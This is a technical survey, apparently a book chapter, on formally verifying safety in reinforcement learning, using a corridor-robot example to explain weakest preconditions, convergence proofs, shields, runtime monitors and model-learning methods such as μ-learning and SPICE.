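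If the robot runs forever, k disappears from the program. The bound outside the pit is then a constant c, which must satisfy 0.05 + 0.95 · c ≤ c. The smallest solution is c = 1, and no ε above 0 gives a better bound than 1 on the chance of a fall. But if the program never takes L in cell 2, the bound can be 0 in cells 2, 3 and 4, since every remaining action there leads back to one of these cells. The chance of a fall is then 0 in both worlds, however long the robot runs. Some shields use the same rule to decide which actions to block.

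The rule does not work for lower bounds. Suppose a loop does nothing forever. One pass leaves every quantity unchanged, so the corresponding rule for lower bounds would let us prove that the loop ends in the pit with probability at least 1, even though it never ends. The upper-bound rule still suits safety proofs, because the designer wants to show that the probability of a fall is at most a certain value.

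Showing that a system will probably succeed requires lower bounds, and proving these takes extra conditions. *Programmatic Strategy Synthesis* (Batz, Biskup and colleagues, 2023) gives a rule for proving lower bounds for loops that mix random and arbitrary choices, and uses bounds to construct strategies. One of its examples is a version of Nim in which two players take turns removing one, two or three tokens, and whoever takes the last token loses. The opponent plays at random. Given a suitable bound for the loop, which a person has to supply, the method removes moves from the program until every remaining way of playing wins with probability at least 2/3, for any number of tokens.

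Software can check a proposed bound, but the formulas grow quickly. *Scalable Probabilistic Program Verification via Typed Extended Decision Diagrams* (Basgöze, Batz and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that goes through a list of N numbers and tosses a coin for each positive one. Written out in full, the preexpectation has 2^N cases, one for each combination of positive and non-positive entries. But its value depends only on how many entries are positive, so a diagram that merges equal cases grows only with the square of N. With such diagrams, the paper's tool verified a network protocol with 25 participants, while the previous state of the art had managed 5.

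### Convergence when the environment is known

A robot can have a low chance of falling without learning anything useful, for example by staying in cell 4. The other main property to prove about a learner is convergence, meaning that its table or policy approaches the best one.

Mathematicians have proved by hand that many learning methods converge, but these proofs are long, and some have been wrong. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, mentions a peer-reviewed paper with a major result that was entirely wrong and a respected textbook whose second edition repairs a major gap in the first. Proof assistants can rule out such errors. How much a checked theorem tells us about a robot still depends on the theorem's assumptions and on whether it describes an abstract algorithm or a running program.

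The simplest case is a learner that already has a full description of its MDP. *CertRL* (Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues, 2020) proves in Coq that value iteration and policy iteration converge to an optimal policy. Value iteration keeps one number per state. In each round it replaces every number with the highest expected value that a single action can give, counting the reward plus the discounted number of the next state. Policy iteration computes the value of a complete policy, switches to better actions wherever it finds them, and repeats. The corridor has only 16 policies that always act the same way in the same cell, so policy iteration must soon end there.

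The proof that value iteration converges uses the discount factor γ. If two tables differ by at most d, then after one round they differ by at most γ · d. In World A, a table of zeros is at most 5.26 away from the correct values, so after 50 rounds the largest error is at most 0.9^50 · 5.26, or about 0.03.

Value iteration doesn't require a robot to risk falling, because the description of its world already lists where each action leads. If that description is wrong, value iteration still converges reliably, but to the wrong policy. Vajjha and colleagues left methods that don't need a description, such as Q-learning, to future work.

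Vajjha and colleagues prove theorems about algorithms defined as mathematical functions, so a fast implementation that uses matrices would need a further proof that it computes the same functions. Their small example is a turtle on a grid that moves in the opposite direction to the chosen one with probability 1/4, and they prove in Coq that this is an MDP to which the theorems apply. They point out that research on safe reinforcement learning usually assumes that the learning code is correct.

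In *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration*, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2024) used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to verify an algorithm for large MDPs, then exported it as an executable Scala program. Their test case is a ring of computers, each of which either works or is broken and can affect its neighbor. Each additional computer doubles the number of states, so the algorithm approximates the states' values with a weighted sum of a few simple functions, such as one per computer, instead of storing a value for each state.

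Because of the approximation, the theorem does not promise an optimal result. It gives a bound that the user can compute after a run in which the weights have settled:

(1 − γ) · (distance from the optimal values) ≤ 2γ · (error)

The error is the largest difference, over all states, between a state's approximate value and the value obtained by looking one step ahead. With a discount of 0.9, each approximate value differs from the optimal value by at most 18 times this error. If the simple functions suit the problem badly, the error is large and the user can see that the guarantee is weak.

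The program finds the weights by calling an outside solver for linear programs, which are optimization problems with linear constraints. Nobody has verified this solver, so the verified part of the program checks a certificate for each answer and rejects the answer if the certificate is wrong. The program handled a ring of 19 computers, with about half a million states, in 92 seconds. The proof work also improved the published algorithm. For instance, the original description did not mention that variables from different parts of the calculation need different names so they don't interfere.

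About two thirds of the project's 20,000 lines concern the step from the abstract algorithm to executable code, which suggests how much work remains after proving a theorem about an algorithm on paper. Like value iteration, the program needs the transition probabilities as input, and it uses them without checking that they are correct.

### Q-learning in Lean

Q-learning does not use a model of the environment, so its convergence proof must account for a random stream of experience. Zhang completed the first machine-checked proof in November 2025, using the proof assistant Lean 4. Other researchers had already formalized a general theorem that implies the convergence of an older version of Q-learning, but they had not derived that result.

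Zhang proves that the table converges to the correct values with probability 1. A companion theorem covers linear temporal-difference learning, which estimates the value of a given policy as a weighted sum of state features. The weights converge to a known limit if no feature is a weighted sum of the others.

Both theorems are about algorithms on paper. The tables are infinite sequences of exact real numbers, and nothing connects them to a program that rounds its results or has a mistake in line 7. Even an error-free version of the corridor program would fall outside the theorem on Q-learning, for several reasons:

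| The theorem assumes | The corridor program |
|---|---|
| The policy never changes. | The greedy action changes with the table. |
| The learning rate at step t is 1/(t + 2)^ν, with ν between 2/3 and 1. | The learning rate is always 0.5. |
| The run never ends. | The run ends after a fall or after N steps. |
| From every pair of a cell and an action, the learner can reach every other pair. | After a fall, the robot reaches nothing. |

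(There is also a technical condition that excludes strictly periodic behavior. The corridor meets it if the robot sometimes stays in cell 4.)

Some of these differences are harmless. The shrinking learning rate averages out random results, but in the corridor an action in a given cell always has the same result, so a constant rate also works. The exact range of ν comes from the proof technique. The fixed policy is a more serious restriction, since nearly all practical learners change their behavior as they learn. Zhang expects that covering such learners will require major changes to the framework.

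The last assumption in the table is the important one for safety. It rules out traps, which are sets of states that the learner cannot leave. The pit is a trap. To meet the theorem's assumptions, someone has to put the robot back after every fall, and the policy must keep the probability of L in cell 1 above zero.

Suppose both actions in the pit lead back to cell 2 with no reward, and the fixed policy chooses L and R with equal probability. In the long run, the robot lands in the pit on average once every 15 steps in World A and once every 8 steps in World B. A million steps of training in World A would include about 67,000 falls.

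Runs in Zhang's setting have no end, so a fall is only a detour on the way back to cell 2, as it was with the misplaced reset. In World B, going left and falling repeatedly earns a reward of 1 every third step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.9³), or about 3.69, while the total for going right is still 1.8. The table converges to the correct values, as the theorem guarantees, but the correct policy for this task is to fall every third step. A penalty of 1 for landing in the pit would fix this by lowering the total for going left to about 0.37, though the robot would still keep falling during training.

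### Learning with fewer falls

The older theorem by Watkins and Dayan lets the policy change, so the robot could explore less and less as it learns. Suppose that on its k-th visit to cell 1 in World A, it goes left with probability 1/(k + 1)², which is 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16. The chance that it never falls is

3/4 · 8/9 · 15/16 · … = 1/2

This robot has a 1/2 probability of staying safe forever. But even with a reset after every fall, it tries L in cell 1 only a finite number of times, which violates the theorem's condition that it try every action in every state infinitely often.

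If exploration fades more slowly, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the robot with resets does try L infinitely often and the condition holds. Its chance of getting through the first n visits without a fall is then 1/(n + 1), which tends to 0. Under every schedule fixed in advance that satisfies the condition, the robot is certain to fall eventually, so the theorem assumes exploration that a safety requirement forbids.

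In World A, a designer can forbid L in cell 1 and still get the best policy, because the entry for that action starts at its correct value, 0. The convergence theorem cannot assume that an untried action's starting value is correct, since it must also hold in environments where that action leads to the largest reward.

Another way to avoid dangerous trials is to judge a new policy from records of an old one. Off-policy evaluation weights each recorded run by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Suppose the old robot went left from cell 2 with probability 0.05 and the new one always goes left. A recorded run that begins with a step left gets a weight of 1/0.05 = 20 for that step, and a run that begins with a step right gets a weight of 0.

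In *Mechanizing Soundness of Off-Policy Evaluation*, Yeager, Moss and colleagues (2022) used the proof assistant HOL4 to prove that this weighted average is correct on average and yields a confidence interval for the new policy's expected reward. Their proof covers the mathematics, and they left verifying software to future work. Large weights make the interval wide. For a fixed confidence level, its width grows in proportion to the range of the weighted results, so a range 20 times as large requires 400 times as many runs for the same precision.

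The theorem assumes that the old policy could have produced every run that the new policy can produce. If the robot never went left from cell 2 under the old policy, its records contain no information about the floor of cell 1, and weighting the records cannot add any.

Yeager and colleagues' main example is insulin dosing for people with type 1 diabetes. A standard formula gives one fixed dose for each combination of blood sugar and meal size, so its records cannot be used to evaluate other doses. Evaluating them requires varying the dose at random, but a large random deviation could harm the patient. One remedy is to cap the deviation, but the records can then be used to evaluate only new policies whose doses stay within the cap, even if a better dose lies outside it.

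## Putting a model of the environment into the proof

The attempt to prove that the robot never falls failed because env could return any cell. If the designer writes env as a program, the proof rules apply to it as they do to the rest of the code. Leaving out the rewards, World A needs only one line:

```
if a = L then s′ := s − 1 else s′ := min(s + 1, 4)
```

An environment model is a description, like this one, of how the environment responds to actions. The designer must also choose a safe set, the states the robot is allowed to be in. In the corridor, these are cells 1 to 4, so every step must end with s′ ≥ 1.

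The assignment rule now gives the weakest precondition of each action. For L, replacing s′ with s − 1 gives s − 1 ≥ 1, or s ≥ 2. For R, the condition becomes min(s + 1, 4) ≥ 1, which is true in every cell. The only dangerous choice is L in cell 1, and one extra line before the call to env prevents it:

```
if s = 1 then a := R
```

This line is a shield, a filter that is computed from an environment model and replaces or blocks actions that could lead out of the safe set. With the shield, the designer can prove that "safe is true and s ≥ 1" is an invariant. It holds at the start, where s is 2. On each pass, the shield lets through only an action whose weakest precondition holds in the current cell. So s′ is at least 1, the flag stays true, and line 9 copies s′ into s. The proof doesn't depend on the table or the value of ε, so it would also work if a neural network picked the actions.

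In World A, the shield also removes the conflict between safety and convergence, because the robot can try each of the seven remaining cell-action pairs infinitely often without falling.

### The same shield in World B

Suppose the robot runs the same program and proved shield in World B. The shield allows L in cell 2, so the robot can enter cell 1 and collect the reward of 1. There the shield allows only R, and the robot falls. The proof is correct, but it is about a program in which env is the line for World A, and the floor in World B behaves differently.

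In World B, both actions have the weakest precondition s ≥ 2. Cell 1 is not the pit, but no action taken there is safe. To find the largest set in which the robot can stay, the designer starts with cells 1 to 4 and removes every cell that has no action leading back into the set. This removes cell 1. Cells 2 to 4 each still have an action that keeps the robot in the set, so the process ends. The shield for World B therefore blocks L in cell 2.

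A designer who does not know which world the robot is in can model the result of R in cell 1 as an arbitrary choice between cells 0 and 2. An action then counts as safe only if every possible result is safe, which again leads to the shield for World B. If the robot is in World A, it loses about two thirds of its reward under this shield, as it did under the handwritten ban.

### Shields computed from games

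In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) turned this kind of calculation into a general method for learning programs. They describe the task as a game in which the system picks actions and the environment picks any result the model allows. The system wins if it never violates its safety specification. The shield permits an action only if the system can still win whatever the result.

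One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 liters and must neither overflow nor run dry. While the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 liters flow in every second, and between 0 and 1 liters flow out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 liters, since 6 more liters could flow in before the valve may close. The model doesn't cover energy use, so the learner works out by trial and error how to heat the water using little energy.

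Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shielded system meets its specification in every environment that fits the model. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model and all observations so far, the action could lead to a violation whatever the learner did next. When the corridor's designer allows for both worlds, the shield blocks L in cell 2 because the environment could be World B.

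The game also counts any observation that contradicts the model as a win for the system, which only has to work in environments that match the model. So if the robot steps right from cell 1 and lands in World B's pit, the game counts this as a win for the shield built for World A.

A shield can give the learner a list of allowed actions before it chooses, or replace a forbidden action afterwards. With replacement, the programmer must decide which table entry to update. Suppose the robot picks L in cell 1 of World A and the shield carries out R instead. If the program also records the result under L, both entries approach 4.74, and the table no longer shows that one of the two actions is fatal. Penalizing the forbidden choice would help but would not guarantee that the final policy avoids it. With either method, the shield has to stay in place after training.

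Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on robots in grid worlds, a simulated car, the Atari game Seaquest and the water tank. Computing a shield took two seconds or less for the grids, the car and the tank. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of its training.

### Programs that contain equations of motion

A car moves continuously between one decision and the next, so its model needs differential equations, which give the rate at which each quantity changes. André Platzer's differential dynamic logic, published in 2008, is a logic for programs that mix such equations with control code. Besides ordinary assignments and sequences, these programs can contain the following instructions:

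| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| x := * | Gives x an arbitrary value. |
| ?F | Discards the run if F is false. |
| C₁ ∪ C₂ | Runs one of the two programs, chosen arbitrarily. |
| C* | Repeats C any number of times, including zero. |
| {x′ = t & F} | Lets x change at rate t for any length of time while F stays true. |

(In an equation of motion, a prime marks a rate of change. In the corridor program it marks the next cell.)

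The formula [C] Q means that Q is true in every state that a run of C can reach. Read as partial correctness, the triple {P} C {Q} is the same statement as P → [C] Q, where the arrow means "implies". The usual safety statement has the form

init → [(ctrl; plant)*] safe

The formula init describes the permitted starting states, ctrl is the control code, and plant, an engineering term for the machine under control, contains the equations of motion. The proof combines the loop rule with the rule of consequence, and it needs an invariant that follows from init, remains true after each pass through ctrl and plant, and implies safe.

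In the learning program, the postcondition described only the last state, so the designer needed a flag to cover the whole run. Here the repetition may stop after any number of passes, and the motion may stop at any moment within a pass. Every moment of a drive is therefore the end of some possible run, so the postcondition covers every moment without a flag.

### A car that has to stop in time

Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, use this logic to model a vehicle that must not hit a fixed obstacle. Let d be the distance to the obstacle in meters, v the speed and a the acceleration. Every T seconds the controller picks a value of a between −B, full braking, and A, full acceleration. The equations of motion are

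d′ = −v,  v′ = a

and they apply for at most T seconds, as long as v is not negative. That last condition lets braking stop the car but not push it backward, the mistake in the simulated car that had to brake before an obstacle.

Leaving out errors of perception, the controller may pick a only if

d > v · T + a · T² / 2 + (v + a · T)² / (2 · B)

The first two terms are the distance the car covers before the next decision, and the last is the distance it then needs to stop. The invariant is d > v² / (2 · B), which means the car can still stop if it brakes fully now. Full braking always passes the test when the invariant holds, so the controller always has a safe action.

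Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, can accelerate at 2 m/s² and brake at 5 m/s², and chooses an action every 0.1 seconds. If it accelerates fully until the next decision, it covers 2.01 m and reaches 20.2 m/s, and then needs another 40.8 m to stop. It may therefore accelerate only if the obstacle is more than 42.8 m away. At 42.5 m it may still hold its speed, which requires 42 m, and at 41 m it has to brake.

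On a wet road that allows only 2.5 m/s² of braking, the same calculation gives 83.6 m. Suppose the controller still assumes 5 m/s² and accelerates when the obstacle is 43 m away. At the next decision it brakes as hard as it can, but the car hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s. The proof is still valid for every positive B, but it assumes that a command to brake at 5 m/s² slows the car by 5 m/s every second, which is false on this road.

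### Checks while the system runs

A proof about a model can at least show what to check during the drive. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) turns a verified model into monitors, which are checks that run alongside the system. Each monitor is a formula of ordinary arithmetic, and a proof links it to the model, so nobody has to write the checks by hand.

A controller monitor checks whether ctrl allows the chosen action. For the car, this is the distance test. A model monitor checks whether the change in state over a step is consistent with the equations of motion. If the car brakes at 5 m/s² from 20 m/s, its speed after 0.1 seconds should be 19.5 m/s. On the wet road it is 19.75 m/s, so the model monitor reports a mismatch.

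This warning is useful only if it comes early enough to act on. If the car first brakes hard 41 m from the obstacle, then 0.1 seconds later it has 39 m left and needs 78 m to stop. Braking briefly at 200 m would have revealed the same mismatch in time. The corridor allows no such early test. A model monitor for World A checks that R in cell 1 takes the robot to cell 2. Every earlier step fits both worlds, so the monitor can detect a mismatch only once the robot is in the pit.

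In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended such proofs to the executable program and tested the resulting controllers and monitors on commercially available robots. Safety then depends on whether the physical environment matches the model, which the monitors check during operation.

### Filtering a neural policy

The controller monitor can filter the actions of any learner, including a neural network. Proving the network itself safe is much harder. Many networks consist of units that output 0 when their input is negative and pass a positive input through unchanged. In the worst case, an exact proof has to consider both possibilities for each unit, which gives 2ⁿ combinations for n units.

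Landers and Doryab (2023) explain in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification* that a learned policy makes verification even harder because it acts repeatedly and each action affects its next input. Verifying t decisions in a row is like verifying one network with t times as many units. For a network of 10 units, the worst case is about 1,000 combinations for one decision and about 10¹⁵ for five. Each update during learning also changes the network, so a proof about one version may not hold for the next.

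One alternative is to verify the policy after training. In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) take a trained neural policy and a model of its environment and compute an upper bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. Their method does not restrict training or provide any protection during it.

A filter avoids the problem because its proof treats the network's output as an arbitrary choice, just as the corridor proof treats lines 4 and 5.

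*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) combines such a filter with a model monitor. Its method, Justified Speculative Control, checks after every step whether what just happened is consistent with the model. If so, the learner must choose among the actions that the controller monitor accepts. Otherwise, it may try any action, since the proof no longer gives a reason to prefer the actions that are safe in the model. Fulton and Platzer prove that every state the learner reaches is safe if the model describes the environment accurately.

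Their experiment uses a simulated car that must follow another without hitting it or losing it. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the learned policies from 12,848 starting states. Ordinary Q-learning crashed from 10,492 of them, and the filtered learner crashed from none. They then broke the theorem's assumption by moving the cars 2 units closer together at random with 5% probability. The filtered learner crashed from 5 starting states, and ordinary Q-learning crashed from 10,561. No theorem covers this second result, and larger model errors could have a very different effect.

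### Camera images and continuous actions

These early filters received the exact positions of all objects from the simulator. Hunt and colleagues wanted a learner that takes only images as input. Before learning starts, they train a detector to find the objects that matter for safety, using artificial pictures made by pasting one image of each object onto a background. The filter uses the detected positions, while the policy uses the whole image and can pursue rewards that the detector does not recognize.

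Hunt and colleagues guarantee that every state is safe from the beginning of training. They also show that if the learning method would otherwise converge to the best policy, the filtered version converges to the best safe one. The guarantee assumes that the detector's error has a known limit, that the model includes every transition that can occur, and that safe actions never lead to a state without a safe action. If the measured distance to an obstacle can be 1 m too large, the braking car needs 43.8 m instead of 42.8 m. An error in the model is harder to handle, and they do not use a model monitor that would detect one. A robot in World B with the shield for World A would violate the last assumption as soon as it entered cell 1.

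In four simulated tasks, the filtered learner took no unsafe actions, while PPO, a standard method for training neural policies, took between 3,733 and 13,983 per task. In one task, the learner has an incentive to hit obstacles, because each one it hits disappears and new items appear that it can collect for a reward. The filter blocks these collisions however large the reward, because the safety condition does not depend on it.

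*Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) addressed a different weakness, which is that a shield computed before training stays the same however much the learner improves. Its system, REVEL, pairs a neural network with a backup policy that uses different linear rules in different regions and has a safety proof with an invariant. REVEL takes the network's action only if every next state allowed by a worst-case model lies in the invariant, and otherwise uses the backup. From time to time, it updates the backup to imitate the improved policy and proves the new backup safe, so it never has to verify the network. This matters in practice because the best available tools failed to verify any network from the ten test problems within half an hour.

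REVEL guarantees that every policy it uses during training is safe under the worst-case model. Its designers built this model by hand for each problem, and it does not change during learning. Anderson and colleagues compared REVEL with DDPG, a standard method for continuous actions that they trained with penalties for violations, and with CPO, a method intended for safe exploration. DDPG and CPO each violated the safety condition in eight of the ten problems. In one problem, balancing a pendulum, CPO averaged 9,906 violations per run. REVEL's guarantee takes a lot of computing time. In eight of the problems, updating the backup policy took 87% of the training time on average, and in the slowest case it took nearly eight hours.

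### Risk thresholds and current tools

Ten years after the first shields, using one still required expertise in formal methods. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a library that adds shields to standard learning programs in Python. The user supplies a model, a safety property and a risk threshold.

TempestPy defines the risk of an action as the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state if the system takes that action once and then behaves as safely as possible. This is the smallest preexpectation of a quantity that is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere. The shield allows actions whose risk is at most the threshold. If no action qualifies, it allows the least risky ones. In cell 1 of World B, both actions have a risk of 1, so a correct model could not help a robot already there.

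A limit on the risk of each action is weaker than a limit on the risk of a whole run. Suppose the floor of cell 1 in World A is slightly slippery, so that R leads from there to the pit with probability 0.02. Going left from cell 2 then has a risk of 0.02, since the robot can step back once and stay away afterwards. A threshold of 0.05 per action allows this move every time, but after 100 visits to cell 1, the probability that the robot has fallen is about 87%.

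In one of Pranger and Könighofer's tests, the learner had to cross slippery tiles next to lava. With shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, it collected high rewards early and had few accidents. Without a shield it also reached a reasonable reward, but the accidents continued throughout training. In another test, the learner had to avoid a pursuer. The shield was computed for the pursuer's worst-case moves, and only the shielded learner found a good way to the goal.

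The current version has to list the model's states one by one, which limits it to small problems. The other main difficulty is writing the model. For grid worlds, the library generates the model from the simulated environment's code, so the two match by construction. A real corridor has no such code, so someone has to find out what the floor is like to write the model.

### How much reward caution costs

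The results of Hunt and colleagues give little support to the common objection that shields prevent a learner from finding high-reward behavior. The table shows the median final reward in their four tasks, where higher is better.

| Task | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting some objects and avoiding others | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Following a car | 529 | 967 |
| Reaching a goal among obstacles | 0.233 | 0.228 |
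| Clearing up items among obstacles | −0.25 | −0.225 |

The only loss is about 2%, which is small compared with the variation between runs. Car following went much better with the filter. The shielded learners of Alshiekh and colleagues also did at least as well as the unshielded ones in every domain, and often learned faster. One reason is that a learner that cannot crash wastes less of its training on crashes.

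Other results show that a shield can reduce reward. REVEL did better than a version of itself with a fixed shield on four of the ten problems, and by a wide margin on two of them. In a car-following problem, the fixed shield made the car slow down earlier than necessary. REVEL's rewards matched or exceeded those of the unprotected DDPG on seven problems. Updating the shield therefore recovered much of the reward lost with a fixed one.

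The experiment with Justified Speculative Control is harder to interpret. The filtered car lost the car ahead from 12,375 of the 12,848 starting states, compared with 2,284 for ordinary Q-learning. The paper's text describes the filtered figure as lower, but its table shows the opposite. However, the filtered car kept a good following distance for 473 starting states, compared with 72 for the ordinary one. The filter always allows the car to drop back, so a learner that has not yet found a good policy falls behind instead of crashing.

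All these experiments ran in simulators, which the designers could model accurately. On a real road, a designer who is unsure of the grip has to choose between the two braking distances. A car that assumes 2.5 m/s² is safe on both roads, but on the dry one it keeps almost twice the distance it needs. To drive closer safely, it needs evidence about the road before it has to brake hard. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) therefore starts with several candidate models and discards those that the observations contradict.

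## Learning the environment model while exploring

Every shield so far relied on a single model written before the robot began to learn. A designer who doubts this model can list several and use observations to rule out the wrong ones. The robot can also fit a model to its own experience, or measure how often each action leads to each result and allow for error in these measurements. Researchers have proved safety theorems for all of these approaches, which differ mainly in what someone must know before the robot starts.

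### Several candidate models

Fulton and Platzer's 2019 method, μ-learning (short for "model update learning"), starts with a finite set M of candidate models. Each candidate has a safety proof, a controller monitor that checks proposed actions, and a model monitor that checks observed steps. The learner can use Q-learning or any other method.

```
while the run continues do
    allowed := the actions that every model in M accepts in s
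    a := the learner's choice from allowed
    (s′, r) := env(s, a)
    update the learner with s, a, r and s′
    M := the models in M that are consistent with this step
    s := s′
```

An action must be safe under every remaining candidate model. When an observation rules out a model, that model's restrictions no longer apply, so the learner may have more actions to choose from.

Fulton and Platzer prove that every state the learner reaches is safe if one of the candidate models describes the environment accurately, even if nobody knows which one. Their proof uses the invariant that the accurate model is still in M. This holds at the start by assumption. The accurate model is consistent with every step the environment can produce, so the algorithm never removes it. Every action the learner takes has therefore passed that model's controller monitor, and the model's safety proof covers the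 next state.

The theorem also requires that every state have at least one action that all the remaining candidates allow. If moving left is fatal in one candidate and moving right is fatal in another, the learner may have no allowed action left.

The theorem gives no protection if the accurate model is not among the candidates. Suppose the two candidate models of a road set full braking at 5 m/s² and 2.5 m/s², but the real road allows 4 m/s². The first hard braking contradicts both models, so M, the set of remaining candidates, is empty. Read literally, the published algorithm then allows every action, because a condition on all the models in an empty set is always true.

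In the corridor, the natural candidates are World A and World B. Only World A accepts L in cell 2, so the robot may only go right from there. Both models accept every action in cells 3 and 4. Every step from cells 2, 3 and 4 has the same result in both worlds, so the robot never observes anything that rules out either model. It stays safe in both worlds, but if it is in World A, it never gets the reward in cell 1.

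With a fixed probability at each step, an active version of μ-learning chooses an action that could eliminate a candidate model, provided that the action is safe under all candidates. Fulton and Platzer prove that M then shrinks to the accurate model with probability 1 if, for every wrong model and in every state, there is an action that is safe under all candidates and reveals the model's error. The corridor does not meet this condition because the only action that distinguishes the two worlds is R in cell 1, and the robot cannot reach cell 1 without an action that is forbidden in World B.

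Exploration is easier for the car in the braking example because braking is both cautious and informative. Suppose the candidate models are a dry road and a wet one. At 20 m/s, with the obstacle 200 m away, full braking is allowed under both, and a brief test of the brakes eliminates one of them. If the test shows that the road is dry, the minimum distance at which the car may accelerate falls from 83.6 m to 42.8 m.

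Even when safe experiments exist, their order can matter. In a counterexample from Fulton and Platzer, the controller sets a quantity x to 0 or 1 once, and x then grows at a rate of 0, 5 or x, depending on the model. Setting x to 1 separates all three models. Setting it to 0 cannot separate the rate 0 from the rate x, and the controller cannot set x again. A learner that accepts any experiment that eliminates at least one model may therefore choose 0 and be left unable to tell those two models apart.

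Writing several models with a proof for each would be a lot of work, so Fulton and Platzer also provide ways to change a model and its proof together. The simplest replaces a general braking force B with a measured value in both the model and the proof. Another adds a disturbance to the equations of motion and widens the controller's safety margins to compensate. A third turns a stationary obstacle into one that moves in a circle, and the new controller keeps away from the whole circle. These changes take a lot of computing, so they are easiest to make before the robot starts.

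Fulton and Platzer's main experiment used a simulated car that follows another car. In each of 1,000 training episodes, the simulator multiplied the cars' relative acceleration by a random factor that was fixed for the episode and hidden from the learner. They compared μ-learning with Justified Speculative Control, their method from the year before, which had only one model and stopped filtering actions whenever an observation contradicted that model. μ-learning had no crashes, compared with 204 for the older method, and collected more reward. It provided the first formal safety guarantee for a learner that does not rely on a single trusted model, although its designers translated the prototype's monitors by hand.

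In another test, a car crossed an intersection where there was another vehicle, then had to avoid a pedestrian who might stay on the sidewalk or step into the crosswalk. The program restored the full set of candidates at the start of each subtask because what the car learned at the intersection was not evidence about the pedestrian.

### Weakest preconditions on a learned model

In *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions*, Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig (2022) introduced SPICE, a shielding method that starts without any model of the environment. All three had previously worked on REVEL, whose guarantee depended on a handwritten worst-case model.

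SPICE needs a description of the unsafe states and works in rounds. In each round, the robot acts in the real environment and records every step. SPICE uses all the records so far to fit a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. It then trains a neural policy on simulated runs in this model. From the second round on, a shield computed from the latest model filters the robot's real actions.

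To check a proposed action, the shield first approximates the model near the current state with a linear formula that has a bounded error. It then works backward from the safety condition to derive a condition on the next few actions, as in a Hoare proof, with the environment model in place of the program.

Take the example that Anderson and colleagues use, a car with a speed limit of 1. Its speed is now 0.9, and the shield looks two steps ahead. If a₀ and a₁ are the next two accelerations, the speeds are

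v₁ = 0.9 + 0.1 · a₀ + e₁

v₂ = v₁ + 0.1 · a₁ + e₂

where the errors e₁ and e₂ lie between −0.01 and 0.01. The postcondition is that v₁ and v₂ are both at most 1. Replacing v₂ and then v₁ with their formulas, and setting each error to its worst value of 0.01, gives

0.91 + 0.1 · a₀ ≤ 1, so a₀ ≤ 0.9

0.92 + 0.1 · a₀ + 0.1 · a₁ ≤ 1, so a₀ + a₁ ≤ 0.8

Suppose the policy proposes a₀ = 1. The shield searches for two accelerations that meet both conditions, with the first as close to 1 as possible. Anderson and colleagues give the answer 0.8, which is correct if accelerations cannot be negative. If the car can brake, the answer is 0.9, because it can then follow with a₁ = −0.1. The shield uses a₁ only to check that a safe continuation exists. It applies the corrected a₀ and repeats the calculation at the next step.

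Some safe regions combine several simpler areas. For example, a robot moving on a plane might be safe wherever x ≥ 2 or y ≤ 1. An exact calculation would have to consider every way of switching between these two areas, and the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of steps. SPICE instead requires the robot to stay in one of the areas for the whole plan. This stricter condition is still sound by the rule of consequence, but it blocks some safe plans.

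The guarantee depends on a number δ, the probability that the real next state differs from the model's prediction by more than the assumed error. If the robot starts in a safe state, it is still safe after i steps with probability at least

(1 − δ)^i

for every i below the planning horizon. With δ = 0.01, this gives 96% after four steps. The theorem has nothing to add about later steps, which may matter more. In the speed example, the worst errors add 0.01 to the speed at every step. A car that cannot brake may therefore exceed the limit at the eleventh step even if it never accelerates, yet a shield that looks two steps ahead still lets it accelerate at 0.8.

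The theorem also takes δ as given, and past observations can be a poor guide to it. If the corridor robot has only visited cells 2, 3 and 4, it has only observed R moving it one cell to the right, except at the end wall. A model that extends this pattern to cell 1 predicts that R leads back to cell 2. This is correct in World A but wrong every time in World B, even though all the recorded data support it.

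SPICE has no shield in the first round because no model exists yet, and the robot follows a random policy. A robot that moves at random in World B has a 79% chance of being in the pit within ten steps. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee anything about this first policy. They suggest starting from a cautious model and refining it, which would require some of the prior knowledge that SPICE was meant to avoid needing.

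The experiments tested SPICE on the ten problems used for REVEL and counted safety violations during training. They compared SPICE with CPO and with CSC-MBPO, a version of SPICE that replaces SPICE's calculation with a neural network that learns to predict the long-term danger of each action.

| Task | CPO | CSC-MBPO | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 684 | 137 | 286 |
| Car racing | 2,047 | 1,047 | 1,169 |
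| Mountain car | 2,374 | 2,389 | 6 |
| Noisy road, two dimensions | 286 | 37 | 31 |
| Obstacle | 708 | 124 | 2 |
| Obstacle, second version | 5,592 | 1,773 | 1,861 |
| Pendulum | 1,933 | 2,610 | 1,211 |
| Road, two dimensions | 103 | 64 | 41 |

No method had any violations on the other two problems. SPICE had more violations than CSC-MBPO on cruise control, car racing and the second obstacle course. Anderson and colleagues suggest this may be because the linear formula can be inaccurate and because the neural network can learn to recognize dangers beyond SPICE's planning horizon.

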